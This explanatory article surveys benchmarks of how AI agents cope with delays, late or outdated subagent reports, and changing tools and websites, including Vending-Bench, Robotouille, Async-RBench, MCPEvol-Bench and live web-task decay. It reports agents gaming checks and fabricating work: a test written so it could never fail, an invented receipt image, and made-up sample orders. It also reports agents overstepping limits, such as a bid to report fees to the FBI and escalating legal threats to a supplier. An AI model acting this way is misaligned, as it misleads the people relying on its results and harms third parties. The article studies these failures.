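Reacting late rarely matters in SentinelBench, because most conditions stay true once met. An email that arrived a minute ago is still in the inbox. Maldaner and colleagues suggest adding conditions that hold only briefly, such as a share price that dips below $500 and recovers. A tool that waits up to a minute between queries to the model could miss them.

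### Acting before the delivery arrives

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes agents that wrongly assumed the event had happened, a mistake the agents that stopped early did not make. The *Vending-Bench* agents run a simulated vending machine, so they order stock by email, wait a few days for the delivery, and have a second agent put the goods in the machine.

The supplier's confirmation gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent often assumes the goods have arrived and asks the second agent to stock the machine. If the delivery comes later in the day, the second agent reports an error. The agent could wait for the email that announces each delivery, or check the storeroom again that afternoon.

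Several agents instead treated the error as a disaster:

- In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee of $2, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.
- In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone to fix the supposed problem. Later it began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and it did this for about 1,300 messages.
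- Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up, believing it was almost out of money when it still had about half of its starting balance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the storeroom once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It never checked again, and sent the supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

The clock in Vending-Bench moves only when the agent does something, so these agents didn't fail by being too slow. Each tool call takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and another tool skips to the next morning. The vending agents relied on a fact that wasn't true yet, unlike the agent in the *EnvOS* clinic booking, which relied on one that was no longer true.

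Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and don't count how often this error occurred, although they say failed runs usually began with it. The models they tested are also old. A harder successor, *AutoVend* (2026), has a single agent run 20 machines from a shared warehouse and allow for delivery times when it orders. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based program. Planning around delays may still be a weakness, but the result also reflects how the agents divided the stock and when they paid for visits to the machines.

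### Cooking while something else cooks

A good agent also does other work while it waits. *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong et al., 2025) tests this in a simulated kitchen, where meat takes several steps to cook and a pot takes several steps to fill. The agent should put the meat on the stove first and cut the lettuce while the meat cooks. An attempt succeeds only if it takes at most 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

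GPT-4o completed 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones. In the synchronous tasks, any food that needs cooking is already cooked. The asynchronous tasks are also generally longer and use more equipment, so waiting doesn't explain the whole gap. More than half of the asynchronous failures came from breaking a rule that allows only one item at a time on a stove, board or other station.

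A fairer comparison runs three of the asynchronous tasks both as designed and with the cooking time set to zero. GPT-4o completed an average of 53% without delays and 30% with them. Each setting had only 30 attempts, but the difference suggests that the delays themselves make the tasks somewhat harder.

Some errors were about time. In a follow-up test that gave GPT-4o more detail about the kitchen's rules, it sometimes assumed meat on a stove was already cooked, much as the vending agents assumed their stock had arrived. In some successful runs, it stood idle while food cooked. Only one of its 11 asynchronous successes used the fewest possible steps, compared with 55.3% of its synchronous ones.

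These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on the asynchronous tasks. The model completed 31% of them with ReAct, the same method GPT-4o used to complete 11%. ReAct has the model reason and then take one action at a time. Qwen3-235B completed 72% with GiG, the paper's own planning method, and 82% with a version of GiG that also drew on experience.

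These tests allowed three times the minimum number of steps instead of 1.5 times, so the extra steps may explain part of the rise from 11% to 31%. *ReCAP* (2025), which introduced another planning method, had already allowed GPT-4o four times the minimum. The difference between 31% and 72% is more informative because the model and the limit were the same. Planning seems to have been a large part of the problem, but delays still cause trouble. In *HaReCAP* (2026), which builds on ReCAP, Qwen3.5-27B completed about three quarters of the synchronous tasks and half of the asynchronous ones.

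### Thinking while the input arrives

An agent in Robotouille can work while food cooks because the kitchen tracks the cooking time, but the agent in SentinelBench can do nothing else during a "wait for" call. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with AsyncLLM, software that runs several copies of one model at once. One copy can watch for new input while another reasons, and each can read the other's unfinished text. AgileThinker split the work similarly in the games, but between two different models.

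The copies share the model's internal record of the text, so they don't have to process each other's words again. The difficulty is that two copies may read the same passages in a different order, and the record depends on position. Many models mark a token's position by rotating the vectors that represent it. Let $q$ be the vector of a new token at position $i$, $k$ the stored vector of an earlier token at position $j$, and $\rho$ the rotation. The model compares the two tokens by computing

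$$\langle \rho(q, i), \rho(k, j) \rangle = \langle \rho(q, i - j), k \rangle.$$

Because only the distance $i - j$ matters, the software can leave the stored vectors unchanged and rotate the new one to match the order in which each copy reads the text.

The Qwen models in these experiments also have layers that compress all earlier text into one matrix, $S$. Each passage changes this matrix from $S$ to $SA + B$, where $A$ and $B$ summarize the passage. The software stores $A$ and $B$ for each passage and applies them in whatever order a copy needs.

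Yakushev and colleagues tested AsyncLLM on 34 monitoring tasks from DevOps-Gym, in which the agent reads a running program's log and has to identify a problem such as a memory leak. One copy of the model skims each new piece of the log and decides whether it deserves attention. A second reasons about the pieces selected, a third checks whether that reasoning has reached a conclusion, and a fourth writes the answer.

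They compared this with three agents that do one thing at a time. The first answers only after reading the whole log, the second can answer after any piece of it, and the third can also skip pieces that look unimportant. In the table, a pass is one run of the model, which produces one token for each active copy.

| Model | Agent | Correct, out of 34 | Passes | Share of log before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
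| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Reads everything | 21 | 8,452 | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Can answer early | 16 | 6,641 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Can also skip pieces | 9 | 3,686 | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | AsyncLLM | 19 | 3,837 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Reads everything | 16 | 8,726 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Can answer early | 15 | 5,749 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Can also skip pieces | 3 | 2,204 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AsyncLLM | 14 | 2,582 | 45% |

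AsyncLLM was about as accurate as the agent that could answer early, and it needed 42% fewer passes with the larger model and 55% fewer with the smaller one. Differences of one to three tasks mean little in a set of 34. Skipping pieces without a second copy to do the reasoning saved as many passes but greatly reduced accuracy. The agent that read everything scored highest with both models, but it gave no warning until the log had ended, which would be too late for many memory leaks.

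AsyncLLM saves time but not computation. It had about two copies active on average, so its 3,837 passes with the larger model produced roughly 7,900 tokens, more than the agent that could answer early produced. But running two copies at once slows each one only slightly. On one H200 GPU, two copies of that model together generated 169 tokens per second, compared with 96 for a single copy.

Even though the model ran in parallel, Yakushev and colleagues had to instruct every agent to consider only problems with resource use and to keep its reasoning short. Without this instruction, the larger model reasoned at length about unrelated issues, fell behind the log and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right. Like AgileThinker, AsyncLLM needs access that providers of closed models don't give, in this case to the model's internal memory.

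## Subagent reports that arrive late, twice or out of date

Copies of a model in AsyncLLM can read each other's unfinished text, but a main agent usually sees much less of a subagent's work. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a subagent in that coding tool works in its own context and returns only the relevant results. The main agent must therefore judge whether a report is still accurate without having seen the work behind it.

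*Async-RBench* tests this judgement. Its opening example is a repository repair in which subagent A reports that the tests pass. Subagent B then finishes a cleanup that changes the code, while subagent C sets up a server. A's report was true when A wrote it, but it now describes an old version of the code, and no message marks it as out of date.

The main agent should adapt the patch to the cleaned-up code, keep C's server setup and rerun the affected tests. If it relies on A's report instead, it releases untested code.

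*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which neither agent makes a mistake. One agent reads a file and starts writing code that calls a function in it. Before it finishes, the other agent renames the function, so the new code doesn't work.

Separate workspaces stop agents from overwriting each other's files. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system, CAID, that scored 63.3% with separate workspaces and 55.5% with a shared one, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. But the main agent still has to combine the patch with the cleanup, and A's report doesn't cover that combination because A tested only the patch.

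### Eight kinds of event

*Async-RBench* adapts 200 tasks from five existing benchmarks, including Gaia2, OSWorld and SWE-bench. There are 25 tasks for each of eight kinds of event. Up to three subagents run at once, each in its own workspace, while the main agent keeps working.

| Event | Example | What the main agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late authoritative report | Invoice details arrive after the agent has checked its folder and summary table | Use the new details and verify the record |
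| Out-of-date report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a new $42 agreement | Keep the new agreement |
| Conflicting reports | Evidence of duplicate indexes arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of slow database writes | Weigh the evidence and revise the ranking |
| Duplicate report | A completion message arrives again after the agent has integrated the tests | Avoid repeating the work |
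| Partial, then complete report | Single columns arrive before the full merge of two spreadsheets | Treat the columns as provisional and check that the rows match |
| Subagent failure | A subagent declines its part of a restaurant delivery | Reassign that part and keep the other routes |
| Wider scope | An audio file arrives after the agent has planned to add it to one slide | Make it play across the slides |
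| Slow subagent | A key diagnosis is late, and fewer subagents can run at once | Decide whether to wait or cancel, and keep finished work |

The last report to arrive may describe an older version of the code. In one recorded run, the agents were fixing a security flaw in Bottle, a web framework, when a subagent rewrote the repository's history. A report on the patch arrived later but included test results from the old revisions. The main agent checked the current code itself. Unlike A's report in the opening example, this one listed the revisions tested, so software could have detected the mismatch.

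Conflicting reports can all be correct. In a task to remove a secret from a Git repository, scans of the current files and the reachable history found nothing, while a scan of the object database found the secret in a leftover object. An agent that followed the majority of the reports would have left the secret in the repository.

A subagent can also fail without crashing. While building a food delivery app, one subagent couldn't find the real application, so it invented eight sample orders and a system for grouping them. The main agent rejected this work, wrote that part itself and kept the results of three other subagents.

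The main agent often has to work out for itself what a late, duplicate or outdated report affects, whereas users who change a request usually say so. Sometimes the agent should change nothing in response.

### Making a report arrive at the wrong moment

An old offer is out of date only if the agent has already saved a newer one. If the subagent with the old offer happens to finish first, the run doesn't test how the agent handles an outdated report. The *Async-RBench* controller therefore releases each report according to the state of the task, and can hold one until the agent has received certain other results or created a certain file.

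The controller adds at most one new result to each call to the main agent. It then waits for at least one response, and by default no more than four, before releasing another result. The controller doesn't tell the agent whether a result is valid or which work it affects.

To prevent a run from stalling, the controller releases a result after a maximum time even if the conditions for its release haven't been met. A result released this way may not test what the developers intended, so the software logs each case.

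### Scoring the response

Each event has a contract, hidden from the agent, that lists what the agent must change, keep, avoid and re-verify, and what must be true at the end of the run. The contract doesn't prescribe an order of actions, and it omits any part that doesn't apply.

The Dynamic Replanning Score gives equal weight to the response and the result. Let $P$ be the average score for the parts that apply among change, keep, avoid and re-verify, and let $Q$ be the score for the final state. Both run from 0 to 1. Each task has one scored event, so a run's score is

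$$\text{DRS} = 100 \times \frac{P + Q}{2}.$$

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra coordinates a research proposal on generating images. A late report adds requirements for efficiency, including speed and peak memory. Terra adds them to the proposal (1 for change) and keeps the original research goals (1 for keep), but never properly checks the revised text (0 for re-verify). The contract contains nothing to avoid. The final proposal meets the requirements, so $Q = 1$ and

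$$P = \frac{1 + 1 + 0}{3} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{DRS} = 100 \times \frac{2/3 + 1}{2} \approx 83.3.$$

This scoring is lenient for a failure whose main danger is untested code. The missing check lowers the score by only 16.7 points, while the added requirements earn credit under both $P$ and $Q$. In the repository example, an agent could get a similar score by adapting the patch and keeping the server without rerunning any tests, as long as the code happened to work.

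The controller's time limit can also weaken a test. In this run, the late report was supposed to follow three other results, but the time limit caused the controller to release it before at least one of them had arrived.

The developers checked the score with three of the models. For each event, they wrote a reference program that carried out the right response, and these programs scored 96.4 to 98.8. They also replayed what each model did when it hadn't seen the report, which scored 3.7 to 16.1, compared with 19.2 to 39.7 for the models' normal responses. So the score reflects whether an agent used the report, and the contracts can be satisfied. But the reference programs knew the requirements in advance, so their scores aren't a fair target for an agent.

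### Results for nine agents

Each agent attempted every task six times. In three runs the results arrived one by one, and in the other three they arrived together after every required subagent had stopped. The score from 0 to 100 applies only to the one-by-one runs. The last two columns give the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the whole task.

| Agent | Score | Duplicate reports | Subagent failures | Success, together | Success, one by one |
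|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.1 | 15.5 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.7 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 41.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 38.2 | 12.6 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 18.7 |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 33.4 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.1 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.6 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 35.7 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 29.8 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.1 | 3.1 | 8.5 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
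| Gemini 3 Flash High | 19.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 |
| Average | 32.6 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 26.0 |

Handling a report well and completing the task are only loosely related. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third on report handling but seventh on task success, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth on report handling and third on task success. An agent can respond correctly to a report and still fail another part of the task.

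The average of 8.6 on duplicate reports is surprisingly low. An agent that ignores a duplicate should do well, because the contract mainly requires it to leave finished work alone. The low average may be partly because a run scores zero if the agent finishes before the event reaches it. A duplicate can arrive only after the original, often when the agent has little left to do. If 80% of these runs had ended before the duplicate came, for example, the remaining runs would have averaged 43.

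A zero for finishing early seems unfair when the event is a duplicate, since the agent already has everything the second copy contains. It makes more sense for a subagent failure, where finishing early can leave part of the task undone. The developers acknowledge that the score treats early finishes and bad responses alike. The averages for late subagents and wider scope were much higher, at 60.7 and 57.5, but the developers note that the eight kinds of event use different tasks, so the low averages for duplicates and failures don't prove that agents find them hardest to handle.

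The developers labelled the problems in a sample of 106 runs, and unreliable verification was the most common. In one run, the agent wrote a test that printed "FAIL" when it found a problem but didn't report an error, so the test could never fail. In another, the agent couldn't find a receipt and generated an image of one with invented contents.

### What ClawArena-Team measures

In *Async-RBench*, the main agent and its subagents always use the same model, so a weak model also has to work from weaker reports. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every main agent the same pool of subagents. Its main agents can read only text and part of the files, so they have to delegate.

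The benchmark has 41 scenarios with 258 rounds of questions, and new or replacement files arrive before 44 of those rounds. The overall score multiplies the share of rounds completed by the average of four measures of how well the agent chose its subagents and limited their access. Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 60.0, completing 74.4% of the rounds and averaging 80.6% on the four measures.

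Xiong and colleagues also found that some agents relied on old information after an update. In a product launch task, the agent acknowledged a correction in conversation but never added it to the document. Similarly, an agent in InterruptBench acknowledged the user's new starting point but left the old one in the form.

ClawArena-Team provides less evidence about timing. Its updates arrive between rounds, not while the agent is working on an answer. Subagents can run in the background and notify the main agent when they finish, but the 12 models used this option in only about 13% of their calls to subagents and workflows. Xiong and colleagues ran each model once. They also didn't score the response to each update separately, so a low score could come from excessive permissions rather than a mishandled report.

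### Does receiving reports one by one cause failures?

All nine agents in *Async-RBench* completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points. The average fell from 29.7% to 26.0%. With 600 runs per agent in each setting, most of the individual gaps could be chance. But if the setting made no difference, the probability of all nine gaps pointing the same way would be only

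$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.004.$$

The subagents ran again in each setting, so their reports could differ. This adds noise to the comparison, but it doesn't explain why every agent did worse in the one-by-one setting, so that setting probably does lower success.

The 3.7-point gap may not be due to how the agents handled the reports. The main agent used more tokens in the one-by-one setting for all nine models, and twice as many for GPT-5.6 Terra. It was limited to 100 responses in both settings, so dealing with each report separately may have left it fewer responses for the task itself. The controller also deliberately holds results back so that they arrive at awkward times, so the gap is a poor estimate of what an ordinary product would lose.

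Agents completed some tasks only when the subagents' results arrived together. In one scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B received a validation report and gave its final answer while another subagent still had the second set of plans. The answer ended the run and cancelled that subagent, and the task failed because the plans and a required record of decisions were missing. In the matching run, all the results arrived together and the agent passed.

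In a database recovery task, the latest changes were in an encrypted log. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 both opened the database before any report had arrived, without backing up or decoding the log. They then filled in the records based on assumptions. Their results had all 11 IDs but listed "apple" as 100 instead of 150. In the matching runs, both agents found the encryption key and decoded the log first.

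The database failures are weak evidence about handling reports, because the agents made their mistake before receiving one. No subagent's report contained the full answer in either setting, so the outcome depended on whether the main agent examined the log itself. The developers also chose these pairs because one run succeeded and the other failed, which can happen by chance even in identical settings. They don't claim that asynchronous delivery caused either kind of failure.

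### Rebuild the plan, or wait

One remedy is to tell the main agent to keep finished work and replan the rest after every report. This raised Terra's score from 39.7 to 42.3, GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.1 to 34.6 and Gemini's from 19.2 to 21.9. It also required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls.

The gains are small, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents followed the instruction. Rebuilding also can't help with a report that arrives after the agent has finished. A harness that blocks the final answer while a required subagent is still working would have prevented the scheduling failure. The *Async-RBench* software records the missing result but lets the run end.

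Premature submission is also a problem in Silo-Bench, another test of groups of agents, where Yang and colleagues blame it for 37.2% of failures.

A simpler option is to wait for all the subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes running subagents in parallel and collecting their results in one response. OpenAI advises users to say in the prompt whether Codex should wait for all of them before continuing.

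Waiting for every subagent to report can also cause failure. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code was rebuilding a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent started 20 subagents 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute task and waited for all of them to finish. Two reported back within ten minutes, but the main agent didn't use their work because the other 18 were still running. It had assumed that subagents could run for two hours. It ran out of time before combining or testing anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

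Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs of Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code in which the main agent could use subagents. They found 804 coordination failures across 650 of these runs. The table shows the kinds of failure most similar to the events in *Async-RBench*.

| Failure | Count |
|---|---|
| A subagent stopped before finishing | 128 |
| Nobody took over a subagent's failed work | 42 |
| A subagent's check never came back | 17 |
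| The main agent didn't use a finished result | 13 |
| An agent merged changes after the final check | 7 |

The last row is the closest to the repository example, and it accounts for less than 1% of the failures. Subagents running out of time caused many more, though the time limits in these tests probably made such failures more common than in ordinary use. The agents in this study also often shared a workspace, and uncoordinated writes accounted for 213 of the failures. Separate workspaces would prevent many of those but leave the main agent with more results to combine and retest.

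## Tools and websites that change between test runs

A subagent's report can go out of date within a single run. Tools and websites also change between runs, so two agents that take the same test a month apart can face different tools or pages.

### How often tools change

Many agents get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools in a standard format. The agent reads a tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts), then calls it. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how these servers change and tested 12 models on successive versions of them.

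Liu and colleagues checked 1,869 servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They blame compatibility problems caused by updates, but some owners may have abandoned their servers.

They also compared 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the earliest versions, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and 22.1% had disappeared. The most common changes were small, such as a reworded description, a new tool or a new optional parameter. Servers tended to gain tools and parameters over time, and their descriptions got longer.

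### Building new versions of old servers

Many old versions no longer run, because the software they depend on has changed. Liu and colleagues therefore took 123 servers that work without a private access key and had language models create new versions:

1. DeepSeek-Chat receives two to five servers and writes a task that needs several of their tools. Liu and colleagues kept 201 tasks that passed checks and trial runs.
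2. Claude Opus 4.5 chooses one of 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool or removing a parameter, and edits the server's code.
3. Software checks the new code, and DeepSeek-Chat writes tests for the changed tools.
4. The second and third steps repeat for up to five rounds.

The wording of each task stays the same. Agents attempt it with the original servers, then with the versions from the third and fifth rounds. A language model scores each attempt from 1 to 10.

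| Model | Original | Third round | Fifth round | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
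| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The percentages are changes in the judge's score, not in the share of tasks completed. Each score is an average of five evaluations. Going by the variation between them, the losses above 10% are too large to be due to chance, but Opus 4.6's loss might be due to chance.

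Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes barely affect weak models because those models already fail at the original workflow. That may be true of Llama and the smaller Qwen, but it doesn't explain Gemma, which started only slightly below GPT-4o and did no worse after the changes.

They also combine performance and stability in one number, $\mu - \sigma$ averaged over all tasks, where $\mu$ is the mean of a model's three scores on a task and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Gemma beats GPT-5.1 on this measure, 4.45 to 4.32, although GPT-5.1 had the higher average score at every stage. The formula also penalizes improvement. A model that scores 5, 7 and 9 on a task gets $7 - 2 = 5$, while one that scores 6 every time gets 6.

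### Which changes hurt most

Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points on average, even though the existing tools stayed the same. Adding a tool and rewording the descriptions of related ones lowered it by 0.90 points, and rewording one tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and removing parameters made almost no difference. These figures are rough because a server had often undergone several changes, and Liu and colleagues divided the effect evenly among those changes.

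Removing tools is probably riskier in practice. Claude was instructed to move the essential functions of any tool it removed into another tool, but real developers don't have to do this.

In one task, the user asks GPT-5.4 to check for high-speed trains from Hangzhou to Beijing. With the original tool, the agent enters the cities and the date, gets a list of trains and scores 10. The new version adds two optional parameters, a minimum and maximum price. The agent sets both to 0, so the tool looks for free tickets and finds no trains. The agent keeps making faulty calls and ends with a score of 4. The original call would still have worked, because it left the prices out.

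This error is hard for software to catch because the call is valid. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tests renamed parameters, outdated examples and look-alike tools. Its remedy checks each call and has the model repair invalid ones. This can catch a call that uses a parameter's old name, but a price of 0 would pass the check.

An update can also change what the same call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes updates that take effect after the model has written a call but before the server carries it out. The call still has the right format, but the new code may send data somewhere else or make it visible to other people. This is an invalidated action, like the click on the clinic appointment that had just moved.

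### Did the agents fail to adapt?

The lower scores show that the tasks are harder with the new tools. Liu and colleagues interpret them as a failure to adapt to change, but each run starts afresh with the current tool descriptions, and the agent has never seen the earlier version.

The original servers also have an advantage, because DeepSeek-Chat wrote the tasks for them and the trial runs used them. In a smaller experiment on 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current servers and 6.63 with real older versions, and both Claude models also did worse with the older versions. Older servers usually have fewer tools and shorter descriptions, so growing complexity can't explain all of the loss. Some of it probably comes from using any version other than the one the task was written for.

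That is still a problem for a company that gives an agent the same job every week. Adding a memory of successful workflows raised GPT-5.4's score on the fifth-round servers from 6.24 to 6.71, and adding reflection or planning helped slightly less. Liu and colleagues don't report scores with these additions on the original servers, so the additions may improve the agent's performance in general rather than its ability to handle changes.

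### Web tasks that expire

Testers can't go back to last month's version of a live website, and tasks written for it can stop working as the site changes. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) checked 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks with saved pages, on the live sites a year after Mind2Web's release. They had already left out tasks tied to specific dates, but 96 of the 780 (12%) no longer worked.

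Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that 47% of 650 Mind2Web tasks were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If tasks expired at 12% a year, only about 23% would have expired after two years, so the researchers probably used a broader definition of expiry.

Pan and colleagues tried to keep 542 of the tasks usable. They graded agents on "key nodes", the steps that every correct route must include. Where possible, they identified each key node by the page's address, because a redesign is less likely to change the address than the position of a button. Software regularly replayed a recorded solution to each task and flagged any step that had stopped working, so a person could fix it. Pan and colleagues repaired 18 tasks in three months, a rate of about 13% of the tasks a year.

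They also report that MindAct, a model trained on the saved pages, beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those pages but did worse than both on the live sites. This is weak evidence that its training had gone out of date, because MindAct completed three of the 40 live tasks and the other two completed four each. The offline test also required the agent to predict the exact recorded actions, whereas the live test accepted other routes.

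### Why scores from different months don't match

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 websites. At the time, developers were reporting success rates of almost 90% on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. People graded six agents on the new test. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, but the other four completed only about 30%.

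Xue and colleagues attribute this gap to easy tasks and lenient automatic grading. A simple agent that searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new test. Ageing doesn't explain the gap, and neither does a move from saved pages to live ones, since both tests use live sites.

Results also become harder to compare as tasks age. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, more than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. Some teams moved the dates forward by eight months, while others didn't explain what they did. The choice of new date affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date.

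Teams also leave out different tasks. *RMSWeb* (2026) kept 588 of the 643, and *Back to Basics* (2026) kept 536. If an agent solves 60% of those 536 tasks and would have failed the other 107, its score on the full set would be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 536}{643} \approx 50\%.$$

*Back to Basics* acknowledges that its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

An agent can fail a task without making a mistake, because a website blocks it or the reference answer is outdated. *Back to Basics* dropped nine sites with 20 tasks from Online-Mind2Web because at least half of the runs on each site ended at a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier. In a test of 100 public tasks, *WebFovea* (2026) found 16 sites that its network couldn't reach. Another 13 tasks had reference answers that were outdated or used a different definition.

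SeeAct, an open-source agent, scored 30.7% in Xue and colleagues' tests. Later in 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported 42.3% for it with GPT-5 on the same tasks. The newer model probably helped, but the websites had also had months to change, and the two scores alone don't show how much each change mattered.

Benchmark designers now try to limit how much changes in tools and websites affect scores. *CAP* (2026) runs each task within about a week of writing it and recommends publishing the test date with the score. *RMSWeb* runs all its models in the same period. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises regular manual checks and an archive of every version of the benchmark. An archive preserves the tasks and answers but not the websites. To measure progress over a year, a tester could rerun last year's agent alongside the new one, provided the old agent's model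 is still available.

### Live services, copies and recordings

A live test includes changes that nobody thought to simulate. Liu and colleagues found that almost half of the hosted servers weren't working by the end of their study, yet none of the 11 kinds of change they simulated makes a server disappear. They also excluded servers that need access keys, though they say companies often maintain these servers and update them more frequently. Websites show different pages in different countries, and some add consent banners where the law requires them. To know whether an agent works for its customers this week, a company has to test the agent on the services those customers use.

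A simulation is better for finding out why an agent fails. *TimeWarp* rebuilds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs from different periods of the web. The articles, products and 231 goals stay the same, so any consistent difference in an agent's score must come from the design.

Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores ranged from 20.4% to 27.8% across the six designs when it read the pages' code. When it used screenshots with labelled buttons and links, its scores ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%. Redesigns therefore seem to cause more trouble for this model when it works from screenshots.

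The same set-up can test whether training on one design carries over to others. The table gives the success rates of the smaller Qwen-3 4B on the first five designs, from oldest to newest.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Oldest design only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% |

In *TimeWarp*, training a model on the oldest website design barely improved its score on that design and halved its score on the most modern one. When the model trained on all five designs, it scored 29.7% on a sixth it had never seen, compared with 23.0% without training. Running this experiment on live sites could take years, and the content would change along with the design. But *TimeWarp* covers only three sites and tested small open models, so stronger agents may cope better.

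A designer can model simulated changes on real ones. *TimeWarp* based its designs on archived pages, and Liu and colleagues took their 11 kinds of change from real version histories. A designer can also test changes that are rare in those records. *AgentPerturb* (2026) removes essential tools and required inputs, changes naming or numbering conventions, and adds near-duplicate tools.

Another option is to record a live service and replay it. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) has an agent complete a task on live MCP servers and saves the results of its tool calls. Other agents then attempt the task with the recording, so they all get the same data whenever they are tested. Without the recordings, scores on the 88% of tasks that require reading live data would depend on the test date.

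A recording contains only what the first agent did, so if another agent makes a call with no recorded counterpart, it gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server. People who reviewed one model's results agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes but only 74% of all its verdicts. The grader therefore rejected many runs that people would have accepted, though missing recordings may not be the only reason.

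Recordings also go out of date, so Kamiński and colleagues periodically rerun the original solutions on the live servers and flag any task that no longer gives the same result.
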